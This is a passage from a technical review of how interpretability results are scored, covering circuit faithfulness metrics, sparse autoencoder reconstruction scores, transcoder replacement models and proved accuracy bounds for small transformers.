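| 2 | 50% |
| 0 | 75% |
| −4 | 87.5% |

The circuit falls short of the model by 1 in every row, but the formula divides this shortfall by a larger and larger range. In practice, a different ablation method usually changes the circuit's logit difference too, so the score can move in either direction.

Averaging over prompts can hide errors that cancel. If the model has a logit difference of 4 on each of two prompts, and the circuit has 9 on the first and −1 on the second, both average 4. With a baseline of zero, the circuit scores 100%, although it gets the second prompt wrong.

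The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the model has differences of 1 and 7, and the circuit has 3 and 5. Dividing the averages gives 100%, but averaging the two percentages, 300% and 71%, gives 186%.

### The indirect object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit in a language model. In GPT-2 small, the circuit performs indirect object identification, where the right answer is the name that appears only once. It contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that one name occurs twice, others steer attention away from that name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

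For the ablation, Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of all other heads with their averages over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is repeated but keeps the information that a name should come next. The full model had an average logit difference of 3.56, and the circuit came within 0.46 of it. The widely quoted figure of 87% is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's, so it implicitly uses a baseline of zero.

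A simpler circuit matched the model's logit difference even more closely, to within 0.1. It left out the "negative name movers", which push against the right answer, and the "backup name movers", which mostly take over when the ordinary name movers are missing. It probably matched so well because leaving out heads that lower the logit difference offset leaving out heads that raise it. Ranking circuits by this score alone would therefore put the less complete explanation first.

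The backup heads came to light when Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%. To check for missing parts of this kind, they proposed a stricter criterion, completeness. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, removing $K$ from the circuit should have about the same effect as removing it from the full model:

$$|m(C\setminus K)-m(M\setminus K)|\ \text{ is small for every } K\subseteq C.$$

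For example, suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which reproduces the model's behaviour on its own. If the proposed explanation is the first circuit, removing that circuit removes the whole explanation, but the model still works because it has the second.

A circuit of 26 heads has $2^{26}$ subsets, or about 67 million. Wang and colleagues tested ten random subsets and each functional group of heads, and found small mismatches. They also tested ten subsets from a greedy search that added one head at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible. These gave mismatches of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. The greedy search found similarly large mismatches for the simpler circuit.

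Random sampling therefore gave false reassurance even for a small circuit, and a sample of fixed size covers a smaller fraction of the subsets as circuits grow. Ten thousand subsets would be 0.015% of all subsets of 26 heads, but about two in a trillion of all subsets of 52 heads. Searching for bad cases is more informative than sampling at random, though finding none doesn't prove that none exist.

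### How the method of ablation changes the score

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices behind any test of a circuit's faithfulness. Researchers choose how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components or edges, which values to put in their place, and which token positions to change. They also choose whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it to a corrupted one, and whether to do this to the circuit or to everything else. No two of the seven earlier studies that the paper compares made the same choices.

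They then retested the indirect object circuit, and its scores ranged from below 0% to above 100% depending on how they did the ablation. Ablating edges gave much higher scores than ablating whole heads. Replacing activations with values from a single corrupted sentence gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, and ablating at every token position lowered the score further. Averaging over more sentences raised the score.

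The test that best fits the original hypothesis ablates edges at the specified token positions, and it gave a median faithfulness score well over 100%. Wang and colleagues might have chosen a different set of edges if they had used this test.

The scores also varied widely between prompts. With the original type of ablation, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent. Such extreme scores arise when the model's logit difference is close to zero. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

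Miller and colleagues show that different ablations can test for different tasks, so no single ablation is the correct one. In one example, they use a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes what share of the preceding characters are x's. One of its edges carries only the position of each token. Setting this edge to zero breaks the program, but replacing its value with one from another input changes nothing, because positions are the same in every input. The edge therefore belongs to the circuit under the first ablation but not under the second. Three automatic search methods had seemed to fail on this model, but they recovered the circuit perfectly once the reference circuit and the search used the same kind of ablation.

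In the indirect object identification task, a circuit tested by ablating with zeros must include everything the model needs, including whatever makes it output a name at all. If the ablation uses averages instead, the circuit only needs the parts that pick the right name. Both tests are reasonable, but they measure different things, so their faithfulness percentages aren't interchangeable.

### Comparisons with random circuits

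A circuit's score is easier to interpret next to the scores of random circuits. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) made 100 random circuits of each size by drawing random paths from the model's input to its output until they had a given number of edges. They then checked whether the proposed circuit matched the model better than at least 90% of the random ones.

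The indirect object circuit easily beat random circuits of its own size, and it also beat random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. However, a random circuit can fail because it lacks a single essential edge. If a circuit keeps each edge with a probability of 90%, it has a 12% chance of keeping all of 20 particular edges and a 0.003% chance of keeping all of 100. Random circuits are therefore easier to beat on tasks with more essential edges, so this baseline becomes less demanding as circuits grow.

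Shi and colleagues also applied three much stricter tests:

- On a random prompt, the circuit and the model should be equally likely to outperform each other.
- With the circuit removed, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's performance.
- Every edge in the circuit should matter more than an irrelevant edge added at random.

Two circuits that programmers had built into small transformers passed all three tests. The indirect object circuit failed all three, and about 20% of its edges could be removed with little effect on how well it matched the model. About 50% of the edges could be removed from a circuit in GPT-2 small that picks a later year than the one in the prompt, again with little effect. These circuits contain real information about the model, but they are neither complete nor minimal.

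A useful complement to the recovery score is the damage done by removing the circuit from an otherwise intact model. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) calls this the kill score, which is 1 when removing the circuit does as much damage as ablating every candidate component. A circuit could score high because it contains general-purpose parts that many tasks rely on, so the paper also measures how specific the damage is to the task. Removing more components does not always do more damage. Using activations from corrupted sentences, Shi and colleagues found that removing the whole model did less damage than removing just the indirect object circuit.

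### Many circuits can pass

More than one explanation can score perfectly on every prompt. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check almost every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. When they ran each possible circuit on its own, 85 reproduced the network's answers perfectly.

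They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the neurons' activations. The circuits averaged about 536 such readings each, for over 45,000 explanations in total. They also started with two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways of locating them in the network with perfect IIA.

As the width of the hidden layers rose from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. These figures are undercounts, because Méloux and colleagues skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network.

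Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, so large models, which learn many tasks, may be less ambiguous than toy networks. However, there is evidence of similar ambiguity in GPT-2. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for circuits that work with everything else set to zero, and penalised each new search for reusing edges from earlier results. Two of the circuits they found for the indirect object task had 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both chose the right name every time, yet they shared only 96 edges, while random sets of those sizes would share about 46.

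Removing either circuit lowered the model's accuracy to about 46%, slightly below chance for a choice between two names. Each circuit therefore passes the usual tests for sufficiency and necessity. But the network without the first circuit still contains 93% of the second circuit's edges, so the drop in accuracy does not show that the first circuit was the only mechanism available.

Chen and colleagues found 20 good circuits, along with one that had only three edges. When they excluded any one of those three edges and searched again, they still found a good circuit. They conclude that the model normally has several distinct mechanisms for the same task, which share few edges. Alternatively, the search itself may supply part of the solution. With tens of thousands of edges to switch on or off, an optimiser may find a combination that gives the right answer in isolation but matters little in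 the intact model. Either way, a high score can't show that a circuit is the only explanation.

### Causal scrubbing

A circuit shows where a computation happens, but an explanation should also include what each part does. *Causal Scrubbing* (Redwood Research, 2022) tests claims about both together. A hypothesis about a network implies that certain activations can be replaced with activations from other inputs without changing the network's behaviour. Causal scrubbing makes all the replacements that the hypothesis permits and checks whether the behaviour changes.

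An experiment on the indirect object circuit shows the idea on a small scale. Wang and colleagues thought that certain heads mainly pass on the position of the repeated name, so changing the name but not its position should have little effect. When they replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences where the position signal differed, the logit difference fell sharply. When they instead used sentences with a different repeated name in the same position, the effect was less than 8% as large as that of disrupting the later heads that use this signal.

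A recovery score leaves the circuit's own activations intact, so it can't show that an interpretation of them is wrong. Causal scrubbing can, because a wrong interpretation will usually permit activation exchanges that reduce the model's performance. But the hypothesis that every detail of every activation matters permits no exchanges, so it always passes. A good result is therefore informative only if the hypothesis permits many exchanges.

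A full test treats each path from input to output separately. Miller and colleagues note that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the method impractical.

### Unstable circuits

Automatic methods now find most new circuits. The exact approach ablates each edge in turn and measures the effect, which takes at least one run of the model per edge. Faster methods estimate all the effects at once from gradients, then keep the edges with the highest scores. In *MIB*, some of the fast methods did very well, but the exact approach was impractical on the larger models.

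The results can depend heavily on the sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from data and ask how much it would vary with a different sample. They resampled their prompts 100 times and repeated the entire search each time, for GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Small changes to the wording of the prompts or the settings of the search produced very different circuits.

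The fast approximations caused only part of this. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a single edge also varied a lot from prompt to prompt. Averaging hides this variation, and small differences in the averages can then change which edges pass the threshold and produce a different circuit. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting how stable a circuit is under resampling, as statisticians do for other estimates. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well in a competition based on *MIB*.

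Circuits also transfer poorly between versions of a task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports results for GPT-2 circuits that contain 5% of the model's edges and were found with a simple gradient method. A circuit found on sentences with two people scored 7% on similar sentences and −62% on sentences with three people. A good score on one template does not rule out such a failure on another.

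### Circuits with proved guarantees

The tests so far check a finite set of prompts. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) instead prove that a circuit's output stays close to the model's for every input in a small region around given examples. They join a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same input, then use verification software to bound the largest possible difference between their outputs. They remove a component only if the bound still holds without it.

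The networks were small image classifiers. The table compares these circuits with those the same search found when it checked only sampled inputs. Sizes are in neurons for the digit task and in filters (groups of neurons that detect the same pattern) for the other two tasks.

| Task | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved | Time, sampled | Time, proved |
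|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| Aircraft position on a taxiway | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

All the proved circuits hold throughout the region, by construction, and they are only slightly larger than the sampled ones. Most of the sampled circuits fail somewhere very close to the inputs on which they passed. Hadad and colleagues can also certify a circuit against a range of ablation values, so the result doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of value within that range.

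They also show why "minimal" needs a careful definition. In one example, removing any one of a circuit's three components breaks it, but removing a particular two leaves a working circuit. A search that removes one component at a time would stop at all three and miss the smaller circuit. Under certain conditions on the range of ablations, adding components never breaks a valid circuit, so the search finds a circuit that would break if any combination of its components were removed.

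The guarantee covers only inputs near the chosen examples and doesn't show that the circuit is unique. Current verifiers also can't handle state-of-the-art models.

### What grows with model size

The number of candidate circuits grows fastest. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges between its heads and layers, so the number of possible sets of edges has almost 10,000 digits. Counted the same way, Llama-3.1 8B has about 1.6 million edges, and the number of sets has nearly half a million digits. Nobody knows what share would pass a given test, but even if only one candidate in $10^{1000}$ did, an enormous number would remain in either model.

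A circuit can also grow while its share of the model's edges stays the same. One per cent of the edges is about 325 in GPT-2 small and 16,000 in Llama-3.1 8B, which is far more than a person could examine one by one.

The unexplained share of performance doesn't clearly grow with model size. Mueller and colleagues measure it at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and average the distance from a perfect score, so zero is ideal. Random circuits score between 0.68 and 0.75. The table shows the best result among the methods they compare.

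| Task | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Simple multiple choice | – | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Easier science questions | – | – | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Harder science questions | – | – | – | 0.18 |

On the indirect-object task, the result is about the same in a model roughly 70 times larger. On the multiple-choice tasks, the unexplained share rises somewhat with model size, but it varies more between easy and hard tasks within Llama. Three or four models from different families are too few to establish a trend.

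These averages also give too much weight to large circuits. *Slaying the Hydra* points out that the step from 1% to 2% of the edges counts no more than the step from 50% to 51%, where almost any method does well. A method could therefore do badly on every circuit small enough to understand and still get a good average.

Researchers who want a single circuit usually set a threshold instead. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, keeps the smallest circuit with an average faithfulness of at least 85%. A circuit could reach that average by recovering 85% of the model's performance on every prompt, or by matching the model on 85% of prompts and recovering nothing on the rest.

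As a model improves, a circuit's failure to reproduce the model's mistakes can become harder to detect. If a model is right 95% of the time, a circuit that always gives the correct answer agrees with it on 95% of prompts but reproduces none of its mistakes. At 99% accuracy, the same circuit would agree on 99%. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) therefore scores circuits against the model's own answers, including the wrong ones. This matters for safety work, where researchers may most want to explain the mistakes.

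Backup components are a further problem because they make an important component look unimportant when researchers ablate it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found this effect across model sizes and families, although the repair was usually incomplete. In GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found that other components restored 0.97 units of logit difference after the loss of ten attention heads. Changes in backup components accounted for 0.51 of those units.

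Some of this repair may come from heads that were already active, rather than from backups switching on. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that in the indirect object circuit, certain heads already counteract the name movers in the intact model. When the name movers are removed, these heads have less to counteract, so their negative effect shrinks and the model seems to repair itself. Under either explanation, ablating one component at a time underestimates each component's normal contribution.

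Larger models have more components that could compensate for damage, and testing combinations of them quickly becomes impractical. But there is no good evidence that larger models compensate for a larger share of the damage. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* is mainly about why compression hurts larger models more, which would be surprising if compensation simply increased with size.

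## Reconstruction scores for sparse autoencoders

A circuit made of attention heads and layers can be hard to interpret because each head or layer does many unrelated jobs. Researchers therefore often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to split a layer's activations into features, hoping that each feature stands for one concept. But an SAE never reconstructs the activations perfectly, and the usual scores make the error look small even though the missing part may include the behaviour someone wanted to explain.

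### How an SAE rebuilds an activation

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use a simple design. Given an activation vector $x$, the SAE computes

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b.$$

The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives every feature in the dictionary a strength, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. The decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ has one direction for each feature, and it adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength. Training adjusts both matrices and the offset $b$ to bring $\hat x$ as close to $x$ as possible.

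The most direct score is the explained variance:

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat x\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\mathbb{E}[x]\|^2}.$$

It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that always outputs the average activation.

Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct activations perfectly without revealing any structure, because it could have an entry for every possible activation and rebuild each one with a single active feature. No real dictionary could be large enough to do this. For structureless activations with only 100 dimensions, explaining 90% of the variance this way would take around $10^{50}$ entries. An easier way to get a high score is to increase $k$, the number of active features, because reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches the number of dimensions. An explained variance therefore means little without the dictionary size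 and $k$.

### Loss recovered

Explained variance treats all parts of an activation alike, although some matter much more to the model's output. A second score therefore measures what the reconstruction does to the model's predictions. Researchers insert $\hat x$ in place of $x$, run the rest of the model as usual, and compute

$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{baseline}}-L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{baseline}}-L_{\text{model}}}.$$

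The reconstruction score is the normalised recovery score used for circuits, with the next-token loss in place of the logit difference. The baseline is usually the loss after replacing the activations with zeros.

Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0 nats per token, which rises to 3.3 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations and to 11.5 when zeros replace them. The loss recovered is 8.2/8.5, or about 96%. The score is high because the baseline is very poor, equal to the loss from guessing at random among 100,000 tokens. An extra 0.3 nats typically lowers the probability of the correct token by 26%. The score stays at 96% however long the text is, but the total added error grows with length. Over 1,000 tokens it reaches 300 nats, which makes the whole text about $10^{130}$ times less probable.

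Researchers know that this baseline is lenient. Arthur Conmy, a co-author of a 2024 SAE paper that used it, said the team kept it mostly for continuity with Anthropic's earlier work. Replacing activations with their average would be a stricter test, but researchers would then have to specify which data to average over.

Explained variance and loss can also rank SAEs differently. *Transport Geometry as a Testable Hypothesis?* (mongoobi, 2026), a blog post about small Pythia models, reports that an SAE for the 410-million-parameter model had higher explained variance than one for the 70-million-parameter model but did worse on loss. The mismatch went away with longer training, so it may only affect undertrained SAEs.

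### Converting the added loss into pretraining compute

The same percentage score can correspond to more lost training in a stronger model, because each further reduction in a language model's loss takes more computing power than the last. An SAE that adds 0.3 nats to the loss therefore cancels the gains from far more computing power in a strong model than in a weak one.

To see how much more, suppose that no model can get below 1.7 nats per token, and that the rest of the loss is proportional to $C^{-0.15}$, where $C$ is the pretraining compute. These numbers are invented but realistic. If an SAE raises a model's loss from $L$ to $L+\Delta$, the result is as good as a model trained with a fraction

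$$\left(\frac{L-1.7}{L+\Delta-1.7}\right)^{1/0.15}$$

of the original compute. The table applies this to three models whose SAEs all have the same loss recovered, with a baseline of 11.5 nats.

| Model's loss | Loss with the SAE | Loss recovered | Equivalent share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3.30 | 96.5% | 25% |
| 2.5 | 2.82 | 96.5% | 11% |
| 2.0 | 2.34 | 96.5% | 0.7% |

The added loss hardly changes from row to row, but the equivalent compute falls by a factor of more than 35.

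Gao and colleagues introduced this measure in 2024 for an SAE with 16 million features, trained on the activations of OpenAI's GPT-4. The SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to replacing the activations with zeros. But GPT-4 with the SAE inserted was only as good as a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. Even a perfect explanation of the weaker model would not explain what the other 90% of the compute had added.

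Conmy objected that the measure takes a lot of resources to compute, because it requires knowing how smaller models in the same family perform. Conmy also objected that its scores can't be compared across places in a model, because inserting an SAE after an attention layer harms the model's performance much less than inserting one into the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Conmy withdrew the second objection after a reply, because researchers could rescale the compute figure against a baseline just as they rescale the loss.

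The resources required may be one reason the older score has survived. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, a July 2026 paper on SAEs that need fewer parameters, still reports loss recovered relative to zeros. It also measures reconstruction error as a ratio of lengths, whereas explained variance uses squared lengths. An error 30% as long as the original vector has only 9% of its squared length, so the two kinds of figure aren't directly comparable.

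### What remains as dictionaries grow

Gao and colleagues found that training a larger SAE reduces reconstruction error, but the formula that best fitted their results includes some error that never goes away. Their formula for GPT-4 implies that with 128 active features, about 18% of the variance would remain unexplained however large the dictionary. They suggest that part of the activations may be noise or have some structure that sparse features can't capture. They also found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same explained variance with the same number of active features.

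In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) looked for structure in the error by trying to predict it from the original activation with a linear map. This should work fairly well if the dictionary merely lacks some features, because a linear map can estimate the strength of a missing direction. Error that no linear map can predict probably has another source.

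In SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, a linear map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector, depending on the SAE. It predicted the squared size of the error better, usually explaining 70–95% of the variance. Tokens that were difficult for small SAEs also tended to be difficult for large ones.

As dictionaries grew, the linearly predictable part of the error shrank. In the middle layers, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant over several orders of magnitude in dictionary size if the number of active features stayed the same. It fell somewhat in other layers, although Engels and colleagues had too few SAEs there to be sure.

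The nonlinear part raised the model's loss about as much as its size would suggest, so it isn't harmless noise. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error, and its features were slightly less interpretable. A better method of choosing feature strengths reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Using SAE outputs from earlier parts of the model worked better, but predicted at most about 10% of the total error.

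If the trend continues, larger dictionaries will reduce only one part of the error. This extrapolation is consistent with the error floor that Gao and colleagues found in a different family of models.

### SAEs on random networks

An SAE with a small reconstruction error may not have found anything the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights.

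A feature's interpretability score measured how well a language model could use a description of the feature to judge whether the right tokens had been marked in examples of text. The same language model had written the description from other examples that activated the feature. A control in which each token received a new random vector every time it appeared scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the versions with random weights scored lower than the trained ones, but in the largest model the scores overlapped, so this test became less able to detect learning as the models grew.

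Reconstruction scores were also often similar for trained and random networks, but the loss-recovered metric is meaningless for a random network, whose loss is very high with or without the SAE. Alignment maps can likewise achieve near-perfect accuracy on untrained networks, so in both cases a good score doesn't establish that training produced the structure.

Descriptions of features in a random transformer can be correct, because the network still gives different words different activations, and a feature can respond to a single word. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if they represent more abstract concepts. A measure of this spread therefore distinguished trained networks from random ones, which the interpretability score had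 failed to do.

The forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* includes a summary of replies from other interpretability researchers, who accepted the results but attributed them partly to the scoring method. This is reasonable, since single-word features are the easiest to describe. But anyone who defends SAEs this way can no longer use the score as evidence.

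Gao and colleagues had already noticed a related flaw. One feature responded to "stop" only in phrases such as "don't stop", yet the description "stop" scored well because it covered all the cases where the feature was active. The flaw gets worse as dictionaries grow, because larger dictionaries have more specific features and so descriptions are more often too broad.

### SAEs with random parts

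In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the SAE instead of the network. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, fixing the decoder directions at random values in one version and the encoder in another. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move, but only within a limited angle of their random starting points.

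The table shows results for Gemma. The probing test measures how well a single feature can identify a concept such as a text's sentiment, where guessing scores 0.50. The editing test swaps feature values to change one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without changing others.

| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
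| Probing | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The probing result is the most damaging, because random directions did as well as learned ones. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary. With over 70,000 features, at least one will match almost any given concept by chance, so the best single match improves as the dictionary grows, even if the features are random.

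The other two tests did detect learning when a part was completely random. Only the soft-frozen version came close to full training, and it was much less random than its name suggests. Its directions could turn by up to 37 degrees, which allows a learned component with up to 60% of the vector's length. That is a lot of freedom in a space with 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

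Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can thus explain much of the variance while missing almost every rare feature. This matters for safety because a model may rarely use the features that people worry about most. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a rejection of SAEs.

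### Whether two SAEs find the same features

Another check is to train the SAE again from a different random starting point. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this for a layer of Llama 3 8B with a dictionary of 131,000 features, and the two runs shared only 30% of the features. Both dictionaries may still describe the activations correctly, but at most one can be the unique set of features the model uses.

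Longer training increases agreement between SAEs, but reconstruction scores don't show when to stop. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), while agreement between SAEs kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. Agreement levelled off at an average best-match similarity of 0.73, about 2.4 times the value for random dictionaries. This baseline is necessary because larger dictionaries are more likely to contain close matches by chance. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that good functional scores do not guarantee reproducible features.

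Better tests of SAE quality can be unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, repeated the tests in SAEBench, the standard collection, on the same SAE with different random seeds. Scores on one test varied by 16–39% at some settings. Chanin advises against using two of the tests and found that even the most reliable one distinguished poorly between variants of the same SAE design. None was as stable as reconstruction error, which is precise but doesn't measure whether the features are meaningful.

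### Replacement models and error nodes

The scores so far are for an SAE at one place in a model. Explaining a whole computation requires replacing many layers at once, so errors can build up. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) did this in *Circuit Tracing* with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. In their cross-layer version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of all later MLP layers. They call the model with every MLP layer replaced by these features a replacement model.

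For an 18-layer model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features and an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. The replacement model chose the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, a transcoder with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%, even though 235 features were active per token.

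Matching a model's most likely token is also easier than matching its loss. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, searched several language models for the subgraph of each size that best reproduces the full model's output. A small subgraph, mostly from the early layers, reproduced the most likely tokens. A replacement could therefore often produce the same most likely token as the full model while leaving out much of the computation.

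To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. They also fix the attention patterns at their original values. The result, called a local replacement model, gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. This agreement is trivial, because the error nodes would supply everything even if the transcoder had no features. The important quantity is how much of the output depends on features instead of error nodes.

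Ameisen and colleagues compute two scores on an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature, input token and error node influences later features and the output. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that doesn't come from error nodes. The replacement score is stricter, counting only the influence that can be traced from the input tokens to the output through features. They compare their cross-layer transcoder with single-layer transcoders.

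| Transcoder | Completeness, prompt A | Replacement score, prompt A | Average path length, prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 steps |
| Single-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 steps |

The two kinds of transcoder have almost the same completeness, but their replacement scores are far apart. Path length can explain most of the gap. If 80% of the influence at each step comes from features, then $0.8^{2.3}$, or about 60%, of the influence along a path of 2.3 steps passes through features at every step. For the single-layer transcoders, the same calculation gives $0.78^{3.7}$, or about 40%. Both figures are close to the measured scores, though this is a rough check because the path lengths come from a different prompt. On a path of ten steps, a completeness of 0.8 would leave about 11%.

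The cross-layer transcoder may use a single feature to represent a concept that the original model builds up over several layers. This shortens the paths in the graph, which can make it easier to trace but less faithful to how the model works.

### Errors over many layers and long prompts

Exact agreement on one prompt also doesn't show that the local replacement model would respond to changes as the original does. Ameisen and colleagues changed a feature in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over the following layers, especially in the size of the effects. Larger dictionaries did not solve this, and the largest were slightly worse, even though their reconstruction errors were smaller.

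Longer prompts make the graphs larger. With about 100 active features per token, a 20-token prompt has 2,000 active features and about 2 million pairs that might be connected. A 200-token prompt has ten times as many features and a hundred times as many pairs. Ameisen and colleagues therefore remove the less influential nodes and count their influence as error. For one short prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, and one with 27 nodes had 0.58. As prompts get longer, keeping the graph small enough to read probably means accepting more error.

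*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and estimates that it gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts tried. Anthropic acknowledges that even on short, simple prompts the method captures only a fraction of the computation, and that understanding the result takes a few hours of human effort.

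Fixing the attention patterns can also leave out the most important step without producing any error nodes, so a graph can have good scores and still explain very little. When Claude completes a second mention of "Aunt" with "Sally", the graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally" but not why the model attended to it. In multiple-choice questions, the graph likewise traces the answer "B" to the option marked B but not to the reason that option was correct.

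The errors also vary greatly between prompts. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a request for malware written in scrambled capital letters, and it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. The transcoder's training data probably included little text like this. An average error measured on ordinary text is therefore a poor guide to the error on unusual prompts, including those people write to get around a model's safeguards.

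## Proved accuracy bounds for small transformers

Most scores for circuits and SAEs cover only a sample of inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead turn an explanation of a network into a proof that it answers at least a certain share of all possible inputs correctly. This guarantee is certain and applies to one network with fixed weights, whereas a generalisation bound holds only with high probability over the choice of training data. The method works on very small networks, but the bounds get much weaker as the proofs take less compute.

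### From an explanation to a bound

A compact proof combines a general argument with a computation. The general argument shows that a certain program, given the weights of any network with a given architecture, never returns a number above that network's true accuracy. Researchers run the program on their network, and the number it returns is a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. They use an explanation of how the network works to decide which calculations the program can skip. The general argument is short, so the number of arithmetic operations in the computation is a good measure of the proof's length.

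Two programs can give a lower bound on a network's accuracy without any explanation of how the network works. One always returns zero, which takes almost no computation but is vacuous. The other runs the network on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes far too long for all but the smallest tasks. A good explanation should allow a bound close to the true accuracy with much less computation than running every input, so Gross and colleagues judge explanations by the tightness of the bound and the length of the proof.

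If the program skips a calculation, it has to use a worst-case bound on the result. Suppose the explained part of a network puts the right answer 5 points ahead of every other answer, and the unexplained part is known only to shift each answer's score by at most 2 points. In the worst case, the right answer loses 2 points and a rival gains 2, so the right answer still wins by 1. If the bound is 3 points instead, a rival could finish ahead, so the program has to count the input as wrong, even if the actual shift is only 0.1.

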